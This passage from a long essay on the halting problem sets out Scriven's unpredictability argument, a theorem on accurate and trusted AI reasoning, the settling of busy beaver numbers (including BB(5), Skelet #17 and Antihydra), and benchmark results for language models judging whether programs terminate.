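if the simulated Alice concludes that it stops: loop forever
if the simulated Alice concludes that it never stops: stop
```

This program takes no input, so it either halts or it doesn't. If the simulation is exact, including everything around her that could affect her thinking, Alice will either reach a wrong conclusion or reach none. Suppose she reasons, "I'm too careful to reach a conclusion, so the simulated Alice won't reach one either, so the program never stops." That is itself a conclusion, and the simulated Alice reaches it too, so the program stops.

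If her friend Bob knows that the simulation is exact and that Alice never draws a wrong conclusion, he can infer that the program runs forever. He could not do the same for a similar program that simulates him. But someone who rejects mechanism can reply that no program could simulate Alice's thinking exactly.

### Predicting a person who wants to be unpredictable

If an exact simulation of Alice existed, it could also predict what she would do. In *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (1965), the philosopher Michael Scriven argued that some choices cannot be predicted, however much the predictor knows. He called people contrapredictive if they care more about proving a predictor wrong than about which option they get. Such motives are common in card games, business and war.

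Suppose that such a person must choose one of several options, has all the predictor's information, and has time to work out everything that follows from it. Scriven proved that true information, however complete, never implies which option this person will pick. If the information implied a certain option, the person would work this out, realise that the predictor expects that option, and pick another. The information would then have implied something false, so some of it would have to be false. Keeping the prediction secret doesn't help the predictor, because the person can work it out.

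Scriven expected the objection that if somebody knew everything about a person, that person would have to do what was predicted. He answered with an experiment in which a partner guesses aloud whether Scriven will turn his head left or right, and he turns it the other way. Each guess has one chance in two of matching what an all-knowing psychologist would have predicted. After ten rounds, the chance that none of the guesses matched is less than one in a thousand. Since Scriven defied every guess, he was almost certainly able to defy a correct prediction once he heard it.

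A machine would pass this test too, because two lines of code are enough to make it do the opposite of an announced prediction. Scriven agreed that a computer is simple to program this way, so his conclusion also covers machines. He thought determinism may be true even though some choices are unpredictable, and that a person's choice might still have an exact explanation afterwards.

David Lewis and Jane Shelby Richardson answered Scriven in their 1966 paper *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*. They accepted that the person might know everything the predictor knows, but objected that both also need time to calculate, and that the time each needs depends on how much the other calculates.

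Suppose that simulating a calculation takes twice as many steps as the calculation itself. A person who can take a million steps faces a predictor that can take two million. The predictor can simulate the person's whole deliberation, including which option the person falls back on when the steps run out, so its prediction is correct. The person can't work out that prediction in a million steps. A person with four million steps could have simulated this predictor and defied the prediction, but a predictor with eight million steps would have predicted that person's choice correctly.

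Scriven's argument requires a predictor and a person who each have enough steps to finish against the other. In the example, each needs at least twice as many steps as the other, which is impossible. Lewis and Richardson use the name "Compatibility Premise" for the assumption that both can finish, and they found no reason to accept it. They thought the premise was easy to miss because "both can do enough" is ambiguous. Each side could have enough steps against any given opponent, but it doesn't follow that both could have enough against each other.

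Lewis and Richardson also considered a person with no deadline, who puts off choosing for as long as the calculation takes. If such a person is possible, so is a predictor with no deadline. When the two face each other, neither can finish, because the other would then finish too and both would have had enough steps after all. Both would therefore calculate forever, which Lewis and Richardson denied anyone could do even in principle.

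Lewis and Richardson accepted a weaker conclusion, that for every predictor there could be a person whom that predictor cannot predict. It doesn't follow that there could be one person whom no predictor can predict. Similarly, the halting theorem shows that every decider fails on some program, but no single program defeats every decider. Scriven compared his result with Gödel's theorem, which gives a new unprovable formula each time someone strengthens the system. That comparison supports only the weaker conclusion, so Lewis and Richardson seem to have the stronger argument. Contrary people can be hard to predict, but this is no evidence that an algorithm couldn't produce their choices.

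### An accurate system that people trust

The most recent argument of this kind returns to halting. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, consider an AI system A that receives a task and either answers or abstains, for example by answering "don't know". They define three properties:

- A is accurate if it is never wrong when it answers. It may abstain as often as it likes.
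- A is trusted by a group of people if they assume that it is accurate. They may base this on a proof, on tests or on a mistake.
- A has human-level reasoning if, whenever a person has a provably correct solution to a task, A has some chance of solving it too.

Panigrahy and Sharan prove that no system can have all three. In their main example, A judges whether programs are "well-behaved", meaning that they halt on every input. If A always answers in finite time and makes no random choices, a short program is enough to defeat it:

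```
Gödel_program:
    if A(Gödel_program) = "well-behaved":
        loop forever
    otherwise:
        stop
```

If A calls this program well-behaved, the program loops forever and A is wrong. So an accurate A never calls it well-behaved, and the program halts. People who trust A can conclude that Gödel_program always halts, although A never gives that answer. Gödel_program halts when A fails to judge it, whereas E ran forever in that case.

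The full proof also covers systems that run forever on some programs or make random choices. It uses traces, where a trace is a complete record of every step in one run of A. The program takes another program P and a trace T as its input. With its lines slightly rearranged, it reads:

```
1  Gödel_program(P, T):
2      if T is not a valid trace of A judging P: return 0
3      if T does not end in the answer "well-behaved": return 0
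4      if (P, T) is not a valid input for P: return 0
5      run P on (P, T) and return "Not" followed by its output
```

Suppose that A is accurate. Then Gödel_program halts on every input, for these reasons:

- Line 2 always finishes, because a trace is a finite record and the program only has to check that each step is one that A could take. It doesn't run A, so it doesn't matter if A sometimes runs forever.
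- Line 3 only reads the end of the trace, and line 4 only checks the format of the input.
- The program reaches line 5 only if T is a genuine record of A calling P well-behaved. Since A is accurate, P halts on every input, including (P, T), so line 5 finishes too.

We still need to show that an accurate A never labels Gödel_program well-behaved. Suppose it did, and let T* be the trace of that run. If we run Gödel_program on the input (Gödel_program, T*), it reaches line 5, because the trace is genuine and ends in "well-behaved". Line 5 runs Gödel_program on the same input, so the program's output would have to equal itself with "Not" in front, which is impossible.

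Panigrahy and Sharan state this last step for any A, but it requires A to be accurate. An inaccurate A may well classify Gödel_program as well-behaved. Line 5 then keeps calling the same program on the same input, so there is never an output to contradict. This gap doesn't affect the theorem, which is about accurate systems.

If A makes random choices, the proof shows that A can never answer "well-behaved", because any possible run with that answer would provide the trace T*.

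Panigrahy and Sharan also give a version with a time limit. For any number of steps L, they build a program that runs A to predict whether the program itself will halt within L steps. If A outputs "no", the program stops at once, and otherwise it loops forever. If A output "no" with more than a few steps left before the limit, the program would halt in time and A would be wrong. An accurate A that runs for far fewer than L steps must therefore output "don't know". Someone who trusts A can prove in a few lines that the program won't halt in time, even if L is a trillion. The question is finite, so anyone could also settle it by running the program for L steps.

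### Systems that are only roughly right

Strict accuracy may seem too much to ask, so Panigrahy and Sharan also consider calibrated systems, whose probabilities roughly match the facts. If A answers "halts" about a program in a fraction p of its runs, and p is above zero, the program's real chance of halting must be within 0.25 of p. The same rule applies to the answer "does not halt".

The program that defeats a calibrated system runs A on the program's own text many times and counts how often it answers "halts". It goes on until a statistical test, with at most a 1% chance of error, shows whether A gives this answer more or less than half of the time. If more, the program loops forever, and if less, it stops. There are four cases, assuming that A itself always finishes:

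| How often A answers "halts" (p) | Real chance that the program halts | Is A calibrated? |
|---|---|---|
| more than 0.5 | at most 0.01 | no, the chance should be above 0.25 |
| exactly 0.5 | at most 0.1, because the test rarely finishes | no, the chance should be at least 0.25 |
| less than 0.5, but not never | at least 0.99 | no, the chance should be below 0.75 |
| never | at least 0.99 | possibly |

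So a calibrated A never answers "halts" about this program, although the program almost certainly halts. Panigrahy and Sharan conclude that A always abstains, which is slightly more than they prove. A could answer "does not halt" in up to a quarter of its runs and still be calibrated. But it would never give the right answer, so it would not have human-level reasoning as they define it.

### Who else can use the proof

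The people in the theorem rely on the premise that A is accurate. Without it, they can prove only that Gödel_program halts if A is accurate, a conditional of the kind Putnam pointed out to Lucas. A can prove that too if it is good enough at logic. Panigrahy and Sharan compare their program to a chess position that ordinary players can solve and a supposedly human-level system can't. But chess players can solve a position from the board alone, while someone who has read Gödel_program and the full text of A still can't show that the program halts without establishing that A is never wrong.

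This premise is also very strong. If A wrongly classified even one program P as well-behaved, line 5 could run forever, so good results on a million test programs would not prove that Gödel_program halts. Panigrahy and Sharan allow trust to rest on tests alone, so what they count as a provable solution may depend on something nobody has proved.

Suppose engineers build a second system, B, which takes "A is accurate" as an axiom. B can go through the same steps as a person and correctly answer that A's Gödel_program is well-behaved. Good's second computer beat the first in much the same way. The people in this theorem differ from A because they assume that A is accurate, and B can make the same assumption without any human insight.

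A itself can't safely assume that it is accurate. A system that did would call its own Gödel_program well-behaved, which an accurate system never does, so it would defeat itself like Chalmers's reasoner who was certain of being consistent. Panigrahy and Sharan discuss adding new axioms to A, and point out that the enlarged system has its own Gödel_program, as at each level of the reflection tower. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz supposes that his own mind is mechanical, derives a similar limit on his mathematical beliefs, and calls such results highly counterintuitive.

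A person, Alice, can also take A's place. The theorem then applies to her only if some program gives the same verdicts as she does. If such a program exists and Alice is never wrong, she will never call the Gödel_program built from it well-behaved, but Bob, who trusts her, can prove that it is. Human-level reasoning here means solving everything that any person can provably solve, so Alice doesn't have it.

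Alice and Bob can't safely trust each other either, if programs match them both. If Alice assumes that everything Bob asserts is true, and Bob asserts that Alice is accurate, she can conclude that she is accurate, which puts her in the same position as the system that assumed its own accuracy. Alexander's families of machines avoid this because each machine trusts only those earlier in the order. Likewise, if people assume that an AI system is accurate, the system can't also take everything they assert as true, act on the consequences and remain accurate.

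Panigrahy and Sharan do not claim to have shown that people can do something no machine can. They distinguish their goal from Lucas and Penrose's, and note the objection that people can't be certain their own reasoning is sound. They also accept that human reasoning is prone to error and that an accurate system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems.

Under their definition, a system has human-level reasoning if it has some chance of being right about each program that a person can judge. It doesn't have to give a proof. A program that tosses a coin to answer "well-behaved" or "not well-behaved" therefore meets the definition, because it has an even chance of being right about every program, though it is not accurate. The theorem leaves open whether a useful system that makes occasional mistakes, as people do, could settle every halting question that people can.

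## The record: halting questions people have settled

A list of the halting questions people have settled would make it easier to judge whether people settle them better than machines could, and such a list exists for small Turing machines. In 1962 the mathematician Tibor Radó introduced the busy beaver game, in which players look for the machine of a given size that runs longest before it stops. To be sure they have found it, they have to know which of the other machines never stop. Each size has only finitely many machines, so one can say exactly how far people have got.

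### Busy beaver numbers

The size of a machine here is its number of states, which Turing called internal conditions. Take every machine with n states that reads and writes only 0 and 1, start each on a blank tape, which holds nothing but 0s, and leave out the ones that never halt. The busy beaver number BB(n) is the largest number of steps that any of the others takes. (Radó also counted the 1s left on the tape, and older papers often mean that count.)

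BB(n) is the largest number of steps that any n-state machine can take before halting when it starts on a blank tape. Anyone who knows BB(n) can therefore settle whether a given n-state machine halts on a blank tape by running it for that many steps. If it is still running, it will never halt. The blank tape is a minor restriction, since extra states can write any desired input first.

The decider that answered "never halts" after a million steps failed because some programs stop later than that. BB(n) is the cutoff that works for machines of size n, so no program can compute BB(n) for every n. No program can compute a larger number for every n either, because that would also work as a cutoff. Dos Santos, Veeriah and colleagues (2026) point out in *At the Limits of Computability* that the busy beaver numbers outgrow every sequence a program can compute.

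Any single busy beaver number is still a whole number that people can hope to find. The first four are 1, 6, 21 and 107. In 1963 Radó called the four-state case "entirely hopeless at present". Allen Brady published a proof of it twenty years later. In 1990 Brady predicted that nobody would ever prove that BB(5) is 47,176,870, but people have since proved it.

### How BB(5) was settled

Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine in 1989 that halts after 47,176,870 steps. To prove that no five-state machine runs longer before halting, someone had to show that each of the others either halts no later or never halts. Two people tried in the 2000s. One reported a few dozen machines left unresolved and the other about a hundred, but outsiders could not easily check their work.

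In 2022 Tristan Stérin started bbchallenge.org, a website where anyone could help, and hundreds of people did. Most had no academic post, and some were anonymous. In the spring of 2024 a contributor known only as mxdys released a complete proof in Coq, a proof assistant since renamed Rocq. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes the proof for human readers.

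There are about 16.7 trillion five-state machines, but most differ only in instructions they never use or in the names of their states. The proof avoids checking these duplicates by building the machines as a tree. It starts with a machine that has no instructions and runs it until it needs one, then makes a new machine for each way of filling that gap and repeats this with each one. When a machine never halts, its branch ends, because the machine never reaches its remaining gaps. This leaves 181,385,789 machines.

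Each machine then goes through a series of partial deciders until one of them settles it:

| Method | Machines settled |
|---|---|
| Loops (cyclers and translated cyclers) | 175,373,810 |
| n-gram closed position set | 6,005,142 |
| Repeated word list | 6,577 |
| Finite automata reduction | 23 |
| Finite automata reduction with weights | 17 |
| Running the machine for up to 47,176,870 steps | 183 |
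| Reduction to a machine already settled | 24 |
| Individual proofs | 13 |

A cycler returns to an earlier configuration. A translated cycler returns to the same pattern further along the tape and keeps drifting in that direction. Translated cyclers make up about 86% of the loops that the loops decider found. It also settles nearly all the machines that halt, since more than 99.99% of them halt within 4,100 steps.

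The other deciders use the same kind of argument as the invariant that showed the loop never reached 100. Each builds a set of configurations that contains the starting one, that the machine can never leave, and in which it never halts. They differ in how they describe the set. The repeated word list decider looks for blocks of symbols that repeat side by side. If 01 appears four times in a row and the threshold is three, it replaces them with "01, three or more times" and continues. Finite automata reduction uses a simple device with a fixed number of states that reads the tape and determines whether each configuration is in the set. The weighted version also keeps a running total.

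### A small machine and a small window

The n-gram decider settled almost all the machines that were left after the loops, and a machine with three states is enough to show how it works:

| State | If it reads 0 | If it reads 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | write 1, move left, go to B | write 1, move right, stay in A |
| B | write 1, move right, go to C | write 1, move left, stay in B |
| C | halt | write 1, move right, go to A |

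Started on a blank tape, this machine builds a block of 1s and sweeps back and forth across it, adding a 1 at each end. No configuration recurs, even shifted along the tape, because the block keeps growing. The machine halts only if it reads a 0 in state C.

The decider tracks only the machine's state and the symbols in three squares, the one being read and the one on either side. When the machine moves, one square drops out of this window and a new one enters. The decider has no record of the new square's symbol, but that symbol must be either the 0 of a blank tape or one that previously dropped out on the side where the new square enters, so the decider tries each of these.

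The machine starts in state A, and all three squares hold 0. It writes 1, moves left and goes to B, where it reads 0 with a 1 on its right. B writes 1 and moves right, where C reads a 1. C moves right again and goes to A, which reads a 0 with a 1 on its left. Another 1 has now dropped out of view on the left, so when A next moves left, the new square on that side might hold either 0 or 1, and the decider follows both possibilities.

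After eleven windows, no new ones turn up. In this list the middle digit is the one that the machine is reading:

| State | Windows |
|---|---|
| A | 000, 100, 101, 110, 111 |
| B | 001, 101, 011, 111 |
| C | 110, 111 |

The machine reads a 1 in both windows for C, so it never halts. The list includes some windows that never occur, such as 101 for B, because the decider tries combinations that the real tape never holds. The proof still holds, because the list also includes every window that does occur. If the list had included a window with C reading 0, the decider would have answered "unknown", and somebody could have tried again with more squares on each side. The decider always finishes because there are only finitely many possible windows.

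### Skelet #17

Georgi Georgiev, a Bulgarian programmer known as Skelet, wrote a program in 2003 that left 43 five-state machines unsettled. It was about 6,000 lines of undocumented Pascal, but it worked well. All thirteen machines that needed individual proofs twenty years later were either among his 43 or among those he had said were easy to prove by hand.

Skelet #1 turned out to be a translated cycler. It starts to repeat itself only after about 5.4 × 10⁵¹ steps, too many to simulate one at a time, and each repetition takes more than eight billion steps. Contributors worked out rules that skip vast numbers of steps at once, and Maja Kądziołka then proved the result in Coq.

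Skelet #17 was the last of the machines to be settled. Its tape holds a list of whole numbers, each written as that many copies of 10, with a single 1 between numbers. For example, 10101110 is the list 2, 0, 1. The machine halts if the first two numbers are ever both 0 while all the others are even. The list can only grow, and it changes according to complicated rules related to Gray code, a way of ordering binary numbers so that each differs from the next in one digit.

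Checking a single list for this condition is easy. The hard part is to describe a set of lists that includes every list the machine reaches, that the machine can never leave, and that contains no list on which it halts. There are informal arguments that no finite automaton can define such a set. If these arguments are right, three of the four deciders that build such sets must fail on Skelet #17, no matter how long they run. A contributor called savask drafted the description of the machine in terms of lists, and Chris Xu proved in a separate paper that the machine never halts. Mxdys found a different proof, whose Coq version is almost 7,000 lines long.

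No decider in the series could settle Skelet #17, but people did so by understanding it. That makes it as good an example as any in the busy beaver game of human insight beating the available software. But the insight was eventually written as a proof that a program can check line by line. Coq now checks all 181,385,789 machines in about 45 minutes on an ordinary laptop.

Insights of this sort also tend to become deciders. In 1983 Brady settled the last of the four-state machines by reading printouts of what they did until he was satisfied, as Blanchard and colleagues report, that none would ever stop. The new proof confirms that BB(4) is 107 without any individual arguments, because three of the deciders settled all 858,909 machines.

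### Six states and Antihydra

BB(6) is too large for anyone to use as a cutoff, even if someone told us its value. In June 2025 mxdys found a six-state machine that halts after more than 10↑↑10↑↑10↑↑8.1 steps, according to BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)*. The double arrow stands for a tower of powers, so 10↑↑3 is 10 to the power of 10 to the power of 10. The bound is a tower of 10s whose height is itself a tower of 10s, and the height of that second tower is a third tower about eight 10s tall. Quanta Magazine's *Busy Beaver Hunters Reach Numbers That Overwhelm Ordinary Math* (2025) describes the number as physically impossible to write out in standard notation.

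BusyBeaverWiki keeps dated lists of the Turing machines that nobody has proved either to halt or to run forever. The six-state list had 1,458,704 machines in May 2023, 999 at the end of August 2026 and 608 on 30 October 2026, counting two machines as one if settling either would settle the other.

Some of these look extremely hard. Antihydra, which contributors picked out in June 2024, has only six states, but following its tape comes down to a simple calculation with a number x and a counter. Start with x = 8 and the counter at 0, and then repeat:

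- If x is even, replace it with 3x/2 and add 2 to the counter.
- If x is odd, replace it with (3x − 1)/2 and take 1 from the counter. If the counter is already 0, halt.

| x | Even or odd | Counter afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | even | 2 |
| 12 | even | 4 |
| 18 | even | 6 |
| 27 | odd | 5 |
| 40 | even | 7 |
| 60 | even | 9 |
| 90 | even | 11 |
| 135 | odd | 10 |
| 202 | even | 12 |
| 303 | odd | 11 |

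The tape holds two blocks of 1s separated by a 0. The left block is as long as the counter, and the right block is four shorter than x. The machine reaches the first row after 11 steps and the second after 47 more, and the rows keep getting longer after that. Dos Santos and colleagues give the exact rules. Antihydra halts if and only if, at some point, the odd values of x outnumber the even ones by more than two to one.

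The odd and even values seem to come in no particular order. If they behaved like fair coin tosses, the counter would rise by half a point per row on average, and the chance that it would ever fall one point below its current level would be about 0.618. The chance that it would ever fall m points is that number to the power m. The counter has passed a billion, and Blanchard and colleagues put the chance that Antihydra ever halts at about 4.84 × 10⁻²²⁴³⁹⁴³⁹⁵. The busy beaver community calls such a machine "probviously" non-halting, from "probabilistic" and "obvious".

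Antihydra is a good test of the idea that people can see from outside whether a program stops. Nearly everybody who understands it is sure that it never halts, but nobody has proved it, so the record lists it as unsettled. This caution is sensible, because Blanchard and colleagues mention that bad probability models can predict with certainty that a machine will halt when a proof shows that it never does. Another machine, with six states, has an estimated chance of halting of about two in five, and nobody has a strong intuition about it.

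The rule is related to the Collatz rule. In 1972 John Conway proved that no algorithm can answer every generalised Collatz question. His proof suggests there may be no general method to apply to Antihydra, but it doesn't show that the question about Antihydra is unanswerable, since that is a single question. The community calls machines like Antihydra Cryptids. Blanchard and colleagues predict that nobody will ever prove the value of BB(6), and say they are keeping up a tradition of such predictions.

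### What AI systems settled in 2026

Between late March and the end of August 2026, the list of unsettled six-state machines shrank from 1,161 to 999, and it shrank by another 391 in the next two months. The September issue of BusyBeaverWiki's monthly newsletter, *TMBR* (2026), cites the growing use of AI solvers as a large factor.

AI systems have also completed whole categories in other versions of the game. One such version is the beeping busy beaver, which the computer scientist Scott Aaronson introduced. In this version, a machine counts if it eventually stops using one of its states for good, even if it never halts. BBB(n) is the largest number of steps that any n-state machine takes before that happens. In August 2026 a contributor called carrino used Claude to settle the last 290 four-state machines in a Coq proof, which established that BBB(4) is 32,779,478, according to the August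 issue of BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026). After that many steps, the winning machine stays in the same state forever, writing a 1 and moving left at each step.

Another version uses Fractran, a programming language that Conway invented, in which a program is a list of fractions. The program starts with a whole number and keeps multiplying it by the first fraction on the list that gives a whole number, and it halts when none does. The program with the single fraction 3/2 turns 8 into 12, then 18, then 27, and halts there because 27 × 3/2 is not whole. BBf(n) is the busy beaver number for Fractran programs of size n. In March 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 proved that all 140 unsettled programs of size 21 run forever, which gave BBf(21) = 31,957,632. The March issue of BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026) adds that size 22 already contains a Cryptid.

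Claude has also worked through the older results. In *Opus 4.6 is great at formal proofs (Rocq/Lean4)*, Stérin (2026) reports that Claude proved 258 of the 260 lemmas in the Coq proof of BB(4) with no human help beyond the prompt, and that 70% of its proofs were shorter than the originals. In July Marcelo Fornet used Claude to translate the proof of BB(5) into Lean, except for Skelet #1 and Skelet #17. The last of these was done on 25 July, according to the July issue of BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026). On the same day, Ramana Kumar published the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture that Lean's kernel accepted, so it is useful that BB(5) also has a proof in Coq.

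Dos Santos and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, gave an AI system a different task. It used runs of unsettled machines to guess a compact rule for what each one did, as people had done for Antihydra, and then proved in Lean that the rule was exact. It did this for eleven six-state machines that had no published analysis. All eleven remain unsettled, because it is still unknown whether their rules ever lead to a halt. But finding such a rule is much of what people mean by understanding a machine.

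These results show that an AI system can now write a new proof for a machine that no existing decider can settle, as Skelet #17 required. They don't show what an AI system would have done alone, because people chose the problems and had already built the deciders and proof assistants.

### Machines that set theory cannot settle

Larger machines can encode famous questions. One with 25 states halts if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is false, and others do the same for the Riemann hypothesis. A machine can also search through all the proofs in ZFC and halt if it finds a proof of 0 = 1. If ZFC is consistent, the search never ends, but by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, ZFC cannot prove this.

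If such a machine has n states, a consistent ZFC cannot prove the value of BB(n). Suppose ZFC proved that BB(n) is some number k. Writing out the machine's first k steps would give a ZFC proof that it is still running at that point. Together, the two proofs would show within ZFC that the machine never halts, which a consistent ZFC cannot prove.

Adam Yedidia and Scott Aaronson described the first explicit machine of this general kind in 2016. It had 7,910 states and used a different statement that ZFC cannot prove. Stefan O'Rear had a machine with 748 states before the month was out. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence*, the smallest had 432 states by August 2025, and several people brought this down rapidly in October 2026, most of them with the help of ChatGPT or Claude. The record on 21 October was 215 states, by Vladimir Reshetnikov, with a proof that Claude helped to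 write in Rocq. (The machine leaves out the axiom of choice, the C in ZFC, which makes no difference to which machines the axioms can prove to run forever.)

The first busy beaver number that ZFC cannot determine is between BB(6) and BB(215). Aaronson conjectures that it is no later than BB(20).

Most mathematicians would say that Reshetnikov's 215-state machine never halts because they trust ZFC, not because they have studied the machine. They would also accept ZFC's consistency as a new axiom, which is the step that builds the tower of reflection. A program can take the same step, and the resulting stronger system has its own corresponding machine. Matthew House has already built a 493-state machine for a system much stronger than ZFC.

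### Bringsjord's argument from progress

In 2006 the logician and cognitive scientist Selmer Bringsjord and seven colleagues, some of whom had looked for busy beavers themselves, argued from busy beaver numbers that human minds hypercompute. They pointed out that if a person were a Turing machine, there would be a limit to the busy beaver numbers that person could ever determine. Yet people keep advancing, and in the group's view, once people have the number for n states, they will eventually get the number for n + 1. If this always holds, people can determine every busy beaver number, which no Turing machine can do. The group meant the argument to be formidable but did not call it conclusive.

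A machine that printed only correct busy beaver numbers would indeed have to stop somewhere or skip some. But the argument also requires that people always find the next number, and the evidence for that is five values. Even going from four states to five took 41 years, and that step happened to involve no Cryptids, which Blanchard and colleagues call surprising and lucky. The six-state case includes one, Antihydra. By BB(215) at the latest, people will also need axioms beyond those of ZFC, and they will have to be right about them. After that they will need more, without end.

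Anyone who expects people to succeed every time is assuming that they can always recognise correct new axioms. Lucas needed people to have the same ability, but nobody has shown that they do, so this expectation gives no independent reason to believe in it. Even if each busy beaver number is within somebody's reach, it doesn't follow that one method or one mind can reach them all. Each number has a program that prints it, for example, but no single program prints every one.

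The beeping busy beaver is also a problem for the argument that steady progress on an uncomputable sequence is a sign of hypercomputation. Aaronson showed that even a computer with a halting oracle could not compute BBB(n) for every n. By that argument, Claude's work on BBB(4) would be a sign that Claude has powers beyond those of a halting oracle, but Claude runs on ordinary computers. Claude settled a finite number of cases, each with a proof, as did the people who found BB(5).

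### Partial halting oracles

Eric Holloway and Jonathan Bartlett make a more modest claim in Mind Matters, which the Discovery Institute publishes. They accept that people cannot settle every halting question, but suggest that people are "partial halting oracles", able to settle many by insight, and that this takes them beyond any algorithm.

Treating human reasoning as a partial oracle avoids the objection that nobody knows whether Antihydra halts. However, a partial decider can also settle some halting questions, and it is only an algorithm. The n-gram decider, which can be described in about forty lines, gives correct verdicts on more than six million five-state machines that the loops decider missed. To go beyond algorithms, a partial oracle would have to give correct verdicts on an infinite set of programs where no single program could give the same verdicts, and people have only ever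 given finitely many.

A program can match any finite set of halting verdicts by looking them up in a table, and such a table exists for five-state machines. The busy beaver community has published a list of all 181,385,789 machines, with the verdict on each and the method that settled it. Anyone can look up a machine there after putting its instructions into the standard order.

Holloway and Bartlett could fairly reply that a table only repeats answers somebody else found, but a program could also find those answers itself. The proofs that settled the five-state machines are all in Coq. A program that went through every possible text in order of length, checking each with Coq, would eventually reach all of them, including the one for Skelet #17. It would take unimaginably longer than people did, which is why insight matters in practice, but the halting problem is about what a program can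 do with unlimited time. The same search would also reach every proof anybody writes in Coq in the future.

To outdo this search, people would have to correctly settle a machine that Coq's rules cannot settle. They probably can, by accepting that those rules are consistent, as in the case of ZFC. But a program that searches for proofs could be given the same assumption and settle the machine too, so people would once again have outdone one program but not another. The record can rule out one program after another as a model of human reasoning, as Skelet #17 ruled out the deciders of 2024, but however long it becomes, some programs will agree with all of it.

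## Tests: machines and people on termination questions

The busy beaver record covers machines that enthusiasts chose to work on, some of them for years. It lists what people and AI systems eventually settled, but it doesn't give an error rate. Since 2025, several groups have measured error rates for language models by asking them about every program in a fixed set with known answers.

### Language models in a verification competition

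In *LLMs versus the Halting Problem*, Oren Sultan and colleagues gave five models the 2,328 C programs from the termination category of the 2025 SV-COMP competition. Competitors have to judge whether each program stops on every possible input. About two thirds of the programs do, and the rest run forever on at least one input.

Competitors may answer "unknown". If they answer that a program can run forever, they must also supply a witness, a graph of program states with a cycle that the program can follow endlessly. A separate tool then checks the witness. The points are very uneven:

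| Answer | Points |
|---|---|
| Correct "always stops" | +2 |
| Correct "can run forever", valid witness | +1 |
| Correct "can run forever", invalid witness | 0 |
| "Unknown" | 0 |
| Wrong "can run forever" | −16 |
| Wrong "always stops" | −32 |

The largest penalty is for answering "always stops" for a program that can run forever, since someone might then use it. That answer gains points on average only if it is right more than 16 times out of 17.

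Sultan and colleagues collected 20 answers from each model for each program. They first scored one answer chosen at random. Then they took ten answers, kept the verdict if all ten agreed, and otherwise recorded "unknown".

| System | One answer | Ten answers that must agree |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3,211 | 3,520 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2,737 | 3,448 |
| CWM | 1,491 | 3,129 |
| Qwen3-32B | 225 | 2,895 |
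| GPT-4o | −5,145 | 546 |
| PROTON (verification tool) | 3,685 | |
| UAutomizer (verification tool) | 3,334 | |
| AProVE (verification tool) | 2,219 | |

The highest possible score was 4,079. With ten answers, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 trailed only PROTON, the 2025 winner. The comparison is rough because the verification tools had at most 15 minutes of processor time per program and the models ran on quite different hardware. It is also dated because the companies behind both models have since released stronger ones.

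The weaker models gained most from abstaining. Qwen3-32B gained more than 2,600 points by answering "unknown" on the 23% of programs where its own answers disagreed. This rule made the model behave more like a partial decider, although its answers could still all agree and be wrong.

### Right answers without valid proofs

When GPT-5 correctly answered that a program can run forever, its witness passed the check only 41.4% of the time, compared with 40.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5 made no formatting errors, and most of the failed witnesses were well-formed graphs that did not describe an endless run the checking tool could confirm.

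Only a justified verdict counts towards the halting problem, so this figure matters more than the scores. But it probably makes the models look worse than they are. The competition accepts a witness if any of several tools approves it, and Sultan and colleagues used just one. The graph format is also awkward, so they tried asking for a condition on the inputs instead. One of their programs works like this:

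```
while y > 0:
    if x < 0:
        y = -x - 1
    otherwise:
        y = y - 1
```

If x is zero or more, y counts down and the loop ends. If x is −1, y becomes 0 and the loop ends. If x is −2 or less, y becomes a positive number and keeps that value. So the program runs forever exactly when x < −1 and y > 0. A hasty reader might well write x < 0 and miss that the loop ends when x is −1.

A human annotator wrote the answer key for this experiment by working out the condition for 40 short programs. Four others each checked a share of them and agreed every time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave an exactly equivalent condition on 87% of first attempts and 96% of the time within three attempts. With graphs, it scored 80% and 83% on the same programs. On another 40 programs with products and squares, its rate for conditions fell to 77% on the first attempt and 87% within three.

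GPT-5's mistakes in the main test were mostly in programs that run several tasks at once, and it got 15% of those wrong. It rarely failed on plain loops, arrays or recursion. All the models did worse on longer programs.

The answers to SV-COMP problems are public, so a model may have seen some of them in training. The models did worse on long programs, and they succeeded at giving answers as conditions, which nobody had published for these programs. Both results count somewhat against memorization, but neither rules it out.

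### A balanced test in Python

CWM, the third model in the table, stands for Code World Model. Meta trained it on records of running Python programs that give the value of each variable after each line. *CWM* (2025), the report by Meta's FAIR CodeGen team, includes a small termination test. The team had a language model translate C programs into Python and checked by hand that no translation changed whether the program always stops. They kept 115 programs that always stop and 115 that can run forever. For each one, a model had to either answer that the program always stops or name an input on which it never does.

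To mark the second kind of answer, the team ran the program on the named input for five seconds. The model got the point if the program was still running and the answer key agreed that it could run forever. This test has the same weakness as any decider with a time cutoff, because a model could score by naming an input on which the program is slow but eventually halts. The team acknowledges that its marking could accept wrong answers but never reject right ones.

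| How the model answered | CWM | Qwen3-32B | Llama-3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| At once | 37% | 49% | 43% |
| After a prompt to work step by step | 55% | 68% | 48% |
| After long reasoning | 94% | 94% | not tested |

A program that always answered "stops" would score 50%, and no model beat that score without reasoning first. After long reasoning, CWM did no better than Qwen3-32B, which suggests that training on execution records gave it no special advantage here. Following a run is a different skill from judging whether it ever ends, as the GOTO demonstration already suggested.

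The team had expected the test to be hard because termination is undecidable, and the 94% result surprised them. But undecidability means only that no single program is right about every case, which doesn't determine how hard it is to judge 230 small programs. The team warns that real software has hundreds or thousands of loops that end for every one that doesn't, so even at a low error rate, false alarms would far outnumber real discoveries.

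### Newer results

Bayer, Zetzsche and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching LLMs Program Semantics via Symbolic Execution Traces*, tested 14 models on 500 tasks from SV-COMP 2025. A hundred of these concerned termination, half with programs that always stop and half with programs that can run forever. The models gave a verdict without a long reasoning phase and did not have to prove it. Three of them show how differently models can fail:

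| Model | Right about programs that always stop | Right about programs that can run forever |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.5% | 89% |
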